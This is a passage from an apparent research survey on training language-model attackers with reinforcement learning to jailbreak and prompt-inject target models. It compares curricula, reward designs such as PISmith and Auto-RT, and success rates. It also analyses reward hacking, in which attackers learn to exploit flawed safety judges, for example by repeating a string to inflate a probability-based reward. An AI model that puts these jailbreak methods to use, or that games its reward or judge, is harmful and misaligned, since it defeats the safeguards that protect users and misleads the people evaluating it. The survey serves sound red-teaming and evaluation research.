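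### How much a few early successes predict

Yin and colleagues also measured some attackers just before and after a new stage. The figures below are for the GitHub cases used in training. Muse-Spark-1.2 is a model from Meta.

| Next target | Earlier targets | ASR@1 and ASR@10 before the stage | ASR@1 and ASR@10 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano | 0.0% and 0.0% | 1.2% and 2.2% |
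| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 1.9% and 6.1% | 29.2% and 58.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 23.1% and 46.7% | 83.8% and 100.0% |

The attacker needed only a few early successes to improve through training. Its initial ASR@10 of 6.1% means that it beat Terra at least once in ten attempts on 11 of the 180 cases, with about 34 successes in 1,800 attempts overall. An attacker this weak would be of little use for testing Terra, but one stage of training raised its ASR@10 to 58.3%.

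A result of zero is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues point out that no successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't prove that success is impossible. If every attempt had the same chance, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 600. The attacker that started from zero ended the stage with about 22 successes in 1,800 attempts, so it probably found something to learn from, and a longer run might have taken it further. The test seems to identify stages that would be too slow to be worth running, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

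The test also treats every result above zero alike. An attacker with a single lucky success in 1,800 attempts would pass, although almost every group would be uninformative. Yin and colleagues did not publish the equivalent measurement for the GPT-4o-mini attacker against Luna, which would have helped check whether the test could have predicted the failure. By their rule, training against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, should also be possible, because the Terra attacker had an ASR@10 of 16.7% against it on the GitHub cases. The researchers couldn't afford that training stage.

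Without further training, the Terra attacker succeeded at least some of the time against all six other models that Yin and colleagues tried. Its ASR@10 was highest against DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731, at 95.4%, and lowest against Gemini-3.6-flash, at 21.8%. Against GPT-6-Luna it was 47.3%. The same small model without reinforcement learning scored zero on five of the six and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2. Success on a hard target therefore predicted some success on other models. After the extra training stage on Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker's ASR@10 against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3 rose from 22.0% to 73.9%.

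This kind of curriculum needs models of suitable difficulty. (Self-play, which OpenAI used for GPT-Red, produces them by training the defender too.) Luna worked well as an intermediate target before Terra partly because the two belong to the same family. A developer testing an unusual system may have no related model to train against first.

None of these runs gave partial credit, so they don't show that partial credit would have failed against Luna or Terra. The comparison scores that Chen and colleagues used helped against GPT-5-nano, but that model is the easiest target in the curriculum that reached Terra. It is an open question whether such scores would lead to a first success on Terra. Repeating the failed Terra run with partial credit and as many queries as the full curriculum used could answer it.

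### Weak and strong targets together

The RL-Hammer recipe also uses an easier model, but it doesn't change targets during training. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) developed it in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* to test defences that had held up well against fixed, prewritten attacks. It trains one attacker with GRPO against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. The attacker succeeds against the undefended model from the start, and the hope is that some of what works there will also work on the defended model.

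This is close to partial credit. He and colleagues describe RL-Hammer's reward as success-only, and each attack does either succeed or fail against each model. But if a designer adds an attack's results against the defended and undefended models, beating only the undefended one earns half the maximum reward, which is credit for a failure if the defended model is the one that matters.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) keep the target fixed and change how the attacker learns from its results. They found that plain GRPO had two problems when successes were scarce. The attacker began to repeat the few attacks that had happened to work, and so stopped exploring. When it did find a new success, the many failures around it outweighed it in training.

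PISmith keeps the attacker exploring by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads probability over the possible next words. An attacker with very low entropy writes almost the same text every time. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a cap, because an uncapped bonus pushed the attacker towards random, incoherent text. The bonus is strongest when the average reward is low and shrinks as the attacker improves.

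To make rare successes count for more, PISmith multiplies their advantages by a weight:

weight = 1 + (γ − 1) × (τ − r) / τ, if r is below τ; otherwise 1

Here r is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded, τ is a threshold, and γ is the largest weight allowed, for example 5. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds. Under plain GRPO, the success has an advantage of +3 and each failure has −0.33, so the nine failures together balance the success. With γ at 5 and τ at 0.5 (a value chosen for this illustration), the weight is 4.2, which raises the success's advantage to +12.6, and each failure stays at −0.33.

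Both adjustments respond continuously to the attacker's success rate, so they act as a kind of schedule, although PISmith's target and reward never change. They don't solve the cold-start problem, because the attacker still has to find its first success by chance.

In the PISmith experiments, Yin and colleagues compared the three methods on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an injection has to influence a single decision by an agent. All three attackers started from the same model with four billion parameters and had the same training data. These are the results against GPT-5-nano:

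| Method | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 11% | 24% |
| RL-Hammer | 86% | 96% |
| PISmith | 95% | 100% |

The results for all three methods come from the PISmith paper, and PISmith may have been tuned more carefully than the other two. Its nine-point lead over RL-Hammer matters less than the large lead that both have over plain GRPO. The comparison between RL-Hammer and plain GRPO is also the closest these experiments come to an ablation of RL-Hammer's joint training. The large gap appears again with Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to resist injections, where ASR@1 was 6% with plain GRPO, 98% with RL-Hammer and 99% with PISmith. Training against an undefended model clearly helped in attacking these targets.

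Joint training did not help against the GPT-5.6 models. When the curriculum researchers trained RL-Hammer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together with Luna, and then with Terra, the attacker scored 0% on both final targets. PISmith alone also scored 0%. Plain GRPO had already achieved some success on GPT-5-nano and Meta-SecAlign-8B, so the other two methods had successes to amplify there. The difference in difficulty between the easy and hard targets was probably also much greater with Luna and Terra. In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues suggest that the two targets in joint training can give conflicting signals, because an attacker keeps earning rewards for methods that work only on the undefended one. They also note the cost of querying a second model.

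Among the methods that keep a success-only reward, PISmith has the clearest ablation. The researchers trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B with and without two adjustments, extra weight on successes and an entropy bonus that encourages exploration. They tested the attackers on 13 sets of tasks, mostly answering questions and summarising documents. The average ASR@1 was 87% for the full method, 57% without the extra weight, 9% without the entropy bonus, and 5% without either. The extra weight therefore added 30 points with the entropy bonus but only 4 without it. RL-Hammer averaged 48% on the same tasks.

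The choice of training tasks also made a large difference. On AgentDojo, PISmith's ASR@1 against GPT-5-nano was 24% after training on one group of office tasks. Adding the GitHub tasks from AgentDyn raised it to 52% with the same algorithm and target. A low success rate may therefore be due to a narrow set of training tasks as much as to a robust target or a poor reward.

### Credit for beating a weakened copy

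Auto-RT changes the score as well as the target. It looks for general jailbreak strategies that work across many harmful requests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, make a weakened copy of the target by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, then test every attack on both models. The reward has three levels:

- 0 if the weakened copy resists;
- 1 if the copy gives a harmful reply and the target does not;
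- 2 if both give harmful replies.

An attack that beats only the copy earns half the reward of a full success. The method is called progressive reward tracking, but it stays the same throughout training, with one copy that the designers choose beforehand. The formula doesn't account for attacks that work on the target but fail on the copy, which the designers found to be rare.

This kind of partial credit has a firmer basis than a judge's estimate of how close an attack came, because the attacker earns it by causing a real failure in a closely related copy of the target. The same classifier checks both models' replies, so the scale doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a promising attack. It is still uncertain whether finding the copy's weaknesses helps the attacker find the target's.

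The near-miss problem from the discussion of partial credit can arise here too. An attack that always beats the copy and never beats the target earns 1 every time. A second attack that beats both models 40% of the time, and neither otherwise, earns 2 when it succeeds and so averages 0.8. This would be a serious problem only if the two models had very different weaknesses. If the second attack also beats the copy whenever it fails on the target, its average rises to 1.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward isn't structured to leave the best policy unchanged, and that the choice of copy is therefore crucial.

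Liu and colleagues choose the copy using a measure called the first inverse rate. They make a series of copies, each fine-tuned on more harmful data than the last, and try the same attacks on all of them. An attack that works on one copy should also work on the later, weaker copies. If it fails on them, the extra fine-tuning has probably damaged the model more broadly. A copy's first inverse rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first in the series to show this reversal. They use the last copy before the rate jumps, but give no numerical rule for what counts as a jump.

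They tested this rule on six copies of each of six targets. Training on the copy it picked gave the best results. Copies beyond that point were easier to attack, but training on them did not produce better attacks on the real target. The curriculum experiments had a similar result with GPT-4o-mini, where more success during training did not always prepare the attacker better.

Auto-RT also stops an attempt early and applies a penalty if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the attack has drifted from the original request. Liu and colleagues tested early stopping and the weakened copy separately. The table gives the ASR on requests not used in training.

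| Target | Target only | With weakened copy | Early stopping, target only | Early stopping, with weakened copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0% | 40.5% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 35.2% | 22.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Yi 6B | 33.8% | 42.3% | 36.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 25.3% | 7.4% | 48.2% |
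| R2D2 | 8.6% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 32.6% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 17.8% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.7% | 16.5% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

This is another direct comparison of rewards, like the three in the previous section. Apart from the penalties, the attackers in the "target only" columns earned nothing for an attack that failed on the target. Adding credit for the copy never lowered the success rate. With early stopping, the typical gain was about 13 points, but it was 41 points on Gemma 2 2B and zero on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

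The benefit of partial credit doesn't closely track the starting success rate. Gemma 2 2B and R2D2 were both hard to attack at first, but partial credit helped greatly with Gemma 2 2B and hardly at all with R2D2. R2D2 was specially trained to resist attacks, and a copy that has lost this protection may no longer share the target's remaining weaknesses, though the ablation doesn't test this explanation.

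The results are less certain than the table suggests. The reported ASR is the average of an attacker's 100 best strategies, and Liu and colleagues picked those strategies using the same requests they report results on. This inflates every column and favours an attacker with a few excellent strategies over one that is reliably good. The figures have no error ranges. Every attempt that reaches the copy also requires an extra reply from a second model, so attackers that make the same number of attempts don't necessarily use the same amount of computation.

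Fine-tuning a copy requires access to the target's weights. Liu and colleagues instead weakened two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, by placing examples in their prompts. On both, the attack success rate rose from about 5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to about 15% with the full method. The full method also includes early stopping, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weakening the target.

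### A fixed series of weakened copies

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses weakened copies of the target, but one after another. The researchers make three copies by fine-tuning the target on 100 harmful examples for one, two or three passes, with more passes producing a weaker copy. The attacker trains on the weakest copy first. The researchers divide 5,000 harmful requests into three parts, one for each copy, and the attacker moves to the next copy when it has worked through the current part, regardless of its success rate.

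In these stages, a failure earns nothing. A success against the current copy earns 1 plus a bonus for being different from the other attempts in the group. An attacker therefore can't earn the bonus by writing varied attacks that don't work. The bonus can also keep a group informative once every attempt in it succeeds.

An earlier warm-up stage uses a different score, which rewards the attacker for staying faithful to the harmful request and for variety, whether or not the target would comply. Before that, the researchers fine-tune the attacker on 2,000 examples of jailbreaks with written reasoning. Jailbreak-R1 prepares the attacker in three ways, and a good final result could be due to any of them.

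The ablation leaves the value of the curriculum unclear. Guo and colleagues found that the warmed-up attacker's reward rose steadily under the curriculum but not when it trained directly on the original target. But a weakened copy of the target is easier to beat, so an attacker facing one should earn more even if it has learned nothing that helps against the original. The paper doesn't report the two attackers' success rates on the same unmodified target, which would show whether the curriculum worked.

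In the published settings, even the last copy has had one pass of harmful fine-tuning, so the tests on unmodified models measure transfer. The attacker's ASR averaged 65.2% across eight models, ranging from 36.0% on Claude-3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna-7B. What the attacker learned was clearly useful outside training, but these results can't separate the contribution of the copies from that of the examples. Without the 2,000 examples, the average was 55.9%.

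Further training against a specific real target helped only slightly. When Guo and colleagues continued training the attacker against Llama-2-7B, its ASR rose by 3.8% on that model but fell by 4.3% on Llama-3-8B. They conclude that different models have different weaknesses. Training against one model may therefore not help against another, even when both come from the same developer, as these two do.

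### Releasing broader goals after successes

The Commonwealth Bank's system keeps the target fixed and changes the goals. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes a generator that gives each goal a specificity level between 0 and 1. Goals at 0.67 or above contain detailed guidance, those from 0.34 up to 0.67 are moderately abstract, and those below 0.34 state only a general aim. The attacker starts with the detailed goals and gets less specific ones as it accumulates wins.

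The system moves to the next goals once the attacker has succeeded often enough on the current ones, without first checking whether the attacker can achieve any of the next ones. The target curriculum, by contrast, uses a selection test to measure the attacker on the next target before switching to it. An attacker could collect enough wins by following detailed guidance and then fail on every goal that lacks it. This risk is smaller here than with a success-only reward, because the bank's graded reward can still give different failures different scores.

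It's also unclear whether the later goals are harder. A broader goal gives the attacker less help, but there may be more ways to achieve it. If the success rate stays level as goals become broader, the attacker may have improved or the goals may have become easier to satisfy. Running one frozen attacker on all three kinds of goal would help distinguish these explanations.

The bank's researchers always used the schedule and the graded reward together, so their results give no evidence about what either contributes to learning. They also don't report whether success on detailed goals predicted success on general ones.

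When a schedule counts wins, a false win recorded by the judge both rewards the attacker and moves it closer to receiving broader goals. The other schedules here mostly don't depend on the judge in this way. The researchers warn of a related problem, that the goal generator may repeat a goal after the attacker has earned credit on it for breaking some other policy. They suggest considering the quality of past rewards when choosing goals, but have not tried it.

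## Audits of rewarded attacks that did not succeed

Most success rates in this field depend on a judge. If the judge counts a failed attack as a success, the reported rate is too high and the attacker trains on the mistake. Researchers who have checked reported successes by hand have found many false ones. They have much less evidence that attackers learn to produce false successes, and even less about how a better judge would change training.

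### Three explanations for a misleading reward

People use "reward hacking" for at least three situations, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

The judge may have made a mistake, as when a classifier marks an unusual refusal as harmful. The attacker did nothing to cause this and may never benefit from it again. A reviewer can confirm a mistake from a single case if they read the goal, the success criterion and the whole reply.

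An attacker may also have learned to exploit a mistake. To establish this, researchers need to show that false wins make up a growing share of the attacker's output across several points in training. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, a defensible report of reward hacking should state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

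Finally, the reward may be accurate but unhelpful. With a staged score, for example, an attacker may keep earning credit for passing an input filter without breaking the model behind it. A better judge would not help, because the judge's scores are already correct. Evidence of this problem would be that partial scores rise and reviewers confirm them, while the verified success rate stays flat.

### A bank's audit of its own wins

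*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes the most detailed audit, by the Commonwealth Bank researchers whose graded reward was described earlier. When they checked early results by hand, they could not confirm all the wins the reward had counted. A naive count can include attacks made while the guardrail was down, or refusals that the judge scored as successes. The study focuses on two kinds of false win.

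The first kind of failed attack leaves out the personal data, such as a particular phone number, that it was supposed to get past a detector. Changing one digit of the number also invalidates the attack. The text may contain someone else's number, so checking that it contains a phone number is not enough.

The bank's live reward requires a direct match with the prescribed value, so it can reject a valid attack that writes the value in an unusual form. The researchers therefore compared other checks, using 800 queries about texts the attacker had written and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. One method reads an image of the text and matches what it finds. Another uses Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic that also serves as the bank's judge. A third uses Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a judgement instead of written text.

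| Method | Present values missed, attacker's texts | Absent values accepted, attacker's texts | Present values missed, public set | Absent values accepted, public set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% | – | – |
| Image reading and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Accepting an attack that omits the value is more dangerous in training than rejecting one that includes it, because it rewards an invalid attack rather than discarding a valid one. If omission always fooled the detector, an attacker that never included the value would earn an average of about 0.135 per attempt under the earlier check and 0.025 under Jev. The first figure could exceed what honest attacks earn against a strong detector. These averages also assume that the attacker omits the value at random, but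 a trained attacker might learn which omissions the check accepts.

In the second kind of false win, the judge credits the attacker for getting the target to break a different policy from the one the attacker was supposed to learn to break. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, but the target instead reveals someone's email address and phone number. The bank's judge is supposed to reject such breaks, but it credited some.

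The researchers searched for credited breaks where the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch with the goal, and found 274. One author then reviewed the goal, the success criterion and the target's reply in each case, and found that none had achieved the selected goal.

### What the 274 cases can and cannot show

The audit shows that the judge can award false wins, but not how often. The researchers chose the cases because they looked wrong, and they don't say how many credited breaks they searched. The 274 cases would be 27% of 1,000 credited breaks but less than 3% of 10,000. The number of false wins could also be higher, because the judge might score a reply wrongly and still give a confident explanation that raised no suspicion.

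Reviewers could estimate the rate of false wins from a random sample of credited breaks. If they drew 100 and found 10 false wins, the true rate would probably lie between about 5% and 18%. A second reviewer would also help, since a single author's decisions don't show how often careful readers would disagree.

The audit also does not show that the attacker had learned to cause these errors, as *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* notes. To find out, the researchers would have to compare random samples of wins from early and late rounds.

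When tested on the 274 false wins, Jev rejected 223, or 81.4%. A judge that rejected everything would score 100%, so this result means little without knowing how Jev treats real breaks. In a separate comparison, Jev rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus had credited. Its much higher rejection rate on the known false wins suggests that it was detecting something about them. However, nobody has checked how many of the other rejected breaks were real.

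That comparison used logged attacks and replies, with Opus's verdicts as the reference. It also included CLM-8B, an open decision model, and Laya, a small open model that the researchers tested before and after training it on Opus's verdicts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Agreement with Opus | Opus's breaks that the model also found | Model's breaks that Opus also found | Implied share of breaks in the test |
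|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.3% | 66.5% | 98.9% | 58% |
| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 90.0% | 66.8% | 56% |
| Laya, before training | 52.7% | 66.5% | 26.3% | 22% |
| Laya, after training | 92.3% | 84.0% | 80.7% | 21% |

The last column suggests that the models did not all judge the same cases. A model that always answered "no break" would agree with Opus 79% of the time on a set with 21% breaks, but only 42% of the time on a set with 58% breaks. Laya's 92.3% and Jev's 80.3% are therefore not directly comparable, although training clearly brought Laya closer to Opus.

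Agreement with Opus is the wrong target where Opus is mistaken, because a perfect imitation of Opus would accept all 274 false wins. The researchers did not report how Laya or CLM-8B treated those cases.

Neither the check for personal data nor the comparison of judges shows how a better judge would affect training. Both use existing texts, and an attacker trained with Jev as its judge would write different ones. It might stop pursuing the wrong goals, but it might also discover attacks like the 51 false wins that Jev accepted. If many of the breaks that Jev rejects are real, successes would become rarer and the attacker would have less to learn from. To settle this, the researchers would have to train two attackers from the same starting point with different judges, then have people review a random sample of wins from each.

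### How reliable judges are under attack

Researchers were concerned about empty successes before most of the current attackers existed. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but the replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many evaluators at the time counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful.

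Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to mark each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT marks whether a reply refused as 0 or 1, and marks how specific and convincing it is on two scales that are each converted to run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores based on searching for refusal phrases were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT scores were 0.01 higher.

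They also found that the jailbreak methods that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse, which is one reason for the empty replies. They tested 37 methods on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. A reward for avoiding refusal could therefore train an attacker to make a target comply but answer poorly.

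StrongREJECT reduces this problem, but it can still give partial credit when the judge is unsure. Under the version of its instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge that is unsure between two scores for specificity or convincingness should give the higher one. This biases scores slightly upward in a one-off evaluation, but in training the attacker can learn to write prompts that exploit it.

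Later evidence is less favourable to judges in general. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack. They then tested four safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and many of the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold of one judge, JailJudge, did not help on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, because its scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

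The researchers had people label only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, since most of the others were plain refusals. These replies are harder to judge than most, so the four judges would presumably do much better on a full log of attempts. But the flagged replies are also the ones that earn high rewards, so errors on them matter most to an attacker's training.

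The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the flagged replies were harmless. It counts 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful replies but gives the percentages the other way round. The counts fit its statement that replies became less common at each higher level of harm, and they would make 78% of the flagged replies harmless. If the percentages are correct instead, 22% were harmless. The labellers also counted replies as harmful when they complied but gave useless instructions, so a standard based on usefulness, like that of Souly and colleagues, would probably class more of the flagged replies as failed attacks.

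Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong, which is another reason not to treat agreement with Opus as proof of correctness. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* cites this work as one reason for not using language models as judges. It instead uses similarity to a reference answer, which has the different errors described earlier.

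*ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge wrongly flagged about 12% of failures and missed about 15% of successes, a kind of estimate the bank's audit could not provide. Two people independently labelled 300 conversations drawn at random from eight pairings of attacker and target, of which 279 remained after broken conversations were removed. Applying the two error rates to different true success rates gives the following results.

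| True success rate | Success rate according to the judge | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 56% |
| 1% | 12.7% | 93% |

At a true success rate of 50%, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the reported rate looks accurate, but at 1%, almost all reported successes are false. The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate against every target, which is pessimistic if a robust target refuses plainly. Still, a judge that is adequate for an easy target can be nearly useless as a reward against a hard one.

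Repeated attempts make false wins more likely. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in 10,000 as a success, an attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request has a 63% chance of at least one false win. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied, makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false wins and the lowest afterwards.

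### When the score rises and success does not

The clearest case of an attacker exploiting its reward is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences. The study used GRPO to train an attacker against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The reward depended on the probability the target model assigned to a particular string, and the attacker could choose both the string and the text around it. The attacker soon learned to repeat the string many times. Language models tend to continue repetition, so the reward rose, but the researchers concluded that the higher reward gave no meaningful evidence about StruQ's robustness.

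This failure came from partial credit of the kind used by Du and colleagues, which rewards an increase in the probability of a chosen text. But a similar score worked well in the same study against another defence, Data Sentinel. Every attempt scored poorly at first, but midway through training the attacker found a few that partly got through and refined them into a working attack. Partial credit helped there because the small improvements led towards a real bypass.

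In early experiments at NVIDIA, described in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on one goal and used a programmed detector as the reward. The attacks were typically less complex, and reward hacking was more common than in their later system, which trained on many goals with a separate marking guide for each. They found no significant examples of it in the later system and suggest that the variety of goals and guides prevented it. Variety could help because a trick that fools one guide may earn no reward under another.

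Their independent test, which measured success on new goals with detectors the attacker had not trained on, partly supports this. The attacker selected on validation results succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model, so it had learned more than how to get high scores from its judge. On the training goals, its success rate as scored by a language-model judge rose from 34% to 85%. The gap between 85% and 29% does not measure false wins, because both the goals and the scoring method changed.

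Optimising against an unreliable judge can also produce real successes along with false ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) tested an attack optimised in this way. People labelled replies that the judge had flagged, which gave an estimate p of the share that were truly harmful. If the judge flagged K replies to a request, the researchers calculated the chance that at least one was harmful as

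1 − (1 − p)^K

If p were 0.22, one flagged reply would count as 0.22 of a success and five would count as 0.71. This correction lowered the success rates, especially for a target trained to resist jailbreaks, but the optimised attack was still clearly more harmful than the method it started from.

Schwinn and colleagues found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as attacks were refined. The judges' scores didn't consistently rise either, so the finding isn't clear evidence of scores rising without success. People also labelled only the flagged replies, so an attack could have caused many more harmful replies without making the average flagged reply any worse. That would fit the researchers' suggestion that these attacks mainly overcome refusals.

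How often a mistake pays also affects whether a model will learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this for models that answer questions and receive a reward when a judge accepts the answer. The researchers estimated exposure, the number of times a model would earn a reward from a particular trick:

exposure = number of attempts × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

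In their experiments, a model exploited a deliberately flawed judge after roughly 300 such rewards. They did not train against another judge because they expected it to give fewer than 0.17 such rewards per step, or about 50 in a full 300-step run.

The bank's run of 50 rounds contains 2,400 attempts. If 4% of them omitted the personal data and a check accepted 13.5% of those, the attacker would receive only about 13 false rewards. That may be too few to learn from, though the threshold will differ between training methods. A judge's error rate alone cannot predict exploitation, because exploitation also depends on how often the attacker triggers the error. A rare error is harmless if the attacker never triggers it, but an attacker that starts being rewarded for an error will trigger it more often.

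### Safeguards for the reward

To prevent false wins, the bank checks the input first, so an attacker gets no credit for an attack that omits the required content. It also scores attacks against the chosen goal, so an easier failure doesn't count.

Several other systems build the goal into the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* marks each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the goal (a), harm (c) and detail (d):

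reward = a × (c + d) / 200

An irrelevant reply earns nothing, however harmful it is. A separate score for the attacker's message also falls close to zero if the message departs from the goal. However, a relevant, detailed and completely harmless reply can still earn 0.5 from the formula above, because harm and detail are added. *SEMA* (2026), which trains attackers for longer conversations, also combines scores for relevance, harm and detail, so drifting from the original request lowers the reward. In both systems a model assigns these scores, so the formulas can prevent credit for pursuing the wrong goal only if that model detects the drift.

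When a measurement breaks, the bank's system provisionally scores the attempt as a failure but leaves it out of the update, because an outage can affect a good attack as easily as a bad one. If the system trained on these scores, the attacker would learn to avoid whatever it happened to write when the service went down. The researchers also count these attempts separately so that more outages do not look like stronger resistance by the target.

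Manual review catches errors that the designers did not anticipate, but it is slow. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses one model for the reward, a different judge for the final test, and human ratings to check that judge. An attacker that has learned the quirks of its reward model should therefore do worse in the final test. This protection is weaker if the two judges make the same mistakes, as happened for some requests in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

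### Checking actions with a program

A program can verify an agent's actions, as Nellessen and Kachman argue, which seems to avoid relying on a judge. But the reward they used for Slingshot also includes a judge's score for the coherence of the attacker's strategy, and verifying the action does not correct that score. Training did not lead Slingshot to produce coherent attacks that failed, but the same reward might do so against a target where success was much rarer.

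A designer can look for the problem by plotting the two parts of the reward separately. If coherence rises and verified success stays flat, the judge may be wrong, or the attacker may be writing better attempts that still fail. People would have to rate attempts from different stages of training to tell which. Nellessen and Kachman checked some of their judge's refusal labels by hand and found them consistent. Coherence is harder to check, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a failed strategy deserves 0.5 or 0.7.

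A verified action also may not show that an attack overcame a safeguard. An agent sometimes fails at a forbidden task because it misunderstands the instructions, not because it refuses, and an attacker could then succeed by giving clearer instructions. Nellessen and Kachman therefore trained only on tasks where more than half of the failures included an explicit refusal, and for the test tasks they required more than 80%.

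Programs make mistakes as well. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that their detectors can miss a success achieved in an unexpected way or record an unusual refusal as a success. *The Attacker Moves Second* also included a competition for human attackers in AgentDojo, where a program decided whether each attack had worked. The program was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals. These appeals are more likely to correct missed successes than false wins, since competitors have little reason to challenge their own wins.

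### Whether success-only rewards are safer

Removing partial credit does not help if the judge is easily fooled into counting a failed attack as a success. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that mark answers to math problems as right or wrong. One of them accepted a single blank space as a correct answer in 66.8% of cases. GPT-4o and other widely used models also accepted some nearly empty answers.

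When real successes are rare, a false win can do more damage under a success-only reward than under a graded one. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the judge wrongly passes one failure in 100. About ten of every 11 rewards are false. If a group contains a single win, the update reinforces it equally strongly whether or not it is real, and penalises all the other attempts equally. A graded reward could still distinguish between those other attempts, although it would add the judge's smaller errors to every group.

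Success-only rewards are easier to audit because a person can check whether each rewarded attack achieved its goal. When a failed attack scores 0.4, there is often nothing definite to verify. Credit for stages is an exception, because a person can confirm from a log whether an attack passed the filter.

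## Studies of what trained attackers repeat

Even if a judge never made a mistake, an attacker could succeed repeatedly with one idea. Suppose it writes 100 messages from one template and 90 succeed. Its ASR is 90%, but its developers have learned about only one weakness, and one fix to the target might bring the ASR close to zero. ASR@10 doesn't reveal the problem, because ten messages from the same template count as a success if any of them works.

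### Measuring attack diversity

Researchers usually measure diversity by using an encoder to score how similar the attacks are in meaning. The lower the average similarity, the more diverse the attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares an attacker with its own state before training. The attacker writes eight attacks for each harmful goal, and Tava averages the distance between every pair of attacks on the same goal. Adding up these averages over all the goals gives

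attack diversity retention = total after training / total before training

A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.5 means they are half as spread out. Tava uses 0.75 as a reference line for narrowing.

Tava also compared attacks by the three-word sequences they shared. By that measure, diversity hardly changed, even in runs where retention fell by almost half. Attacks on the same goal shared few such sequences at any stage, so this measure could miss a common idea expressed in different words.

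Which attacks a study measures also matters. Tava includes failed attacks, while Padmakumar and colleagues measure only successful ones. Beutel and colleagues separate style from subject, because an attacker can request many harmful things in the same format. They estimate which part of the encoder's output reflects the goals, remove it, and compare what remains.

### Narrowing with a success-only reward

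In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker alongside a smaller defender in three separate runs. The attacker was rewarded only when a classifier judged its attack successful. After 24 updates, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the typical success rate during training had risen from about 4% to about 40%.

The attackers did not narrow steadily. In one run, retention rose to 1.66 after the second update before falling. Tava decided to stop partly because of cost, but had already seen that all three runs were clearly below 0.75, so the reported error ranges are not strictly valid.

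In the follow-up study, Tava looked for the cause by training three versions of the attacker for 24 iterations, with one attacker update per iteration. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals. One version trained against a frozen target, and the other two trained against a defender that was updated after every second iteration. One of those two used half the usual learning rate, which makes each attacker update smaller. The table shows success rates against the untrained target.

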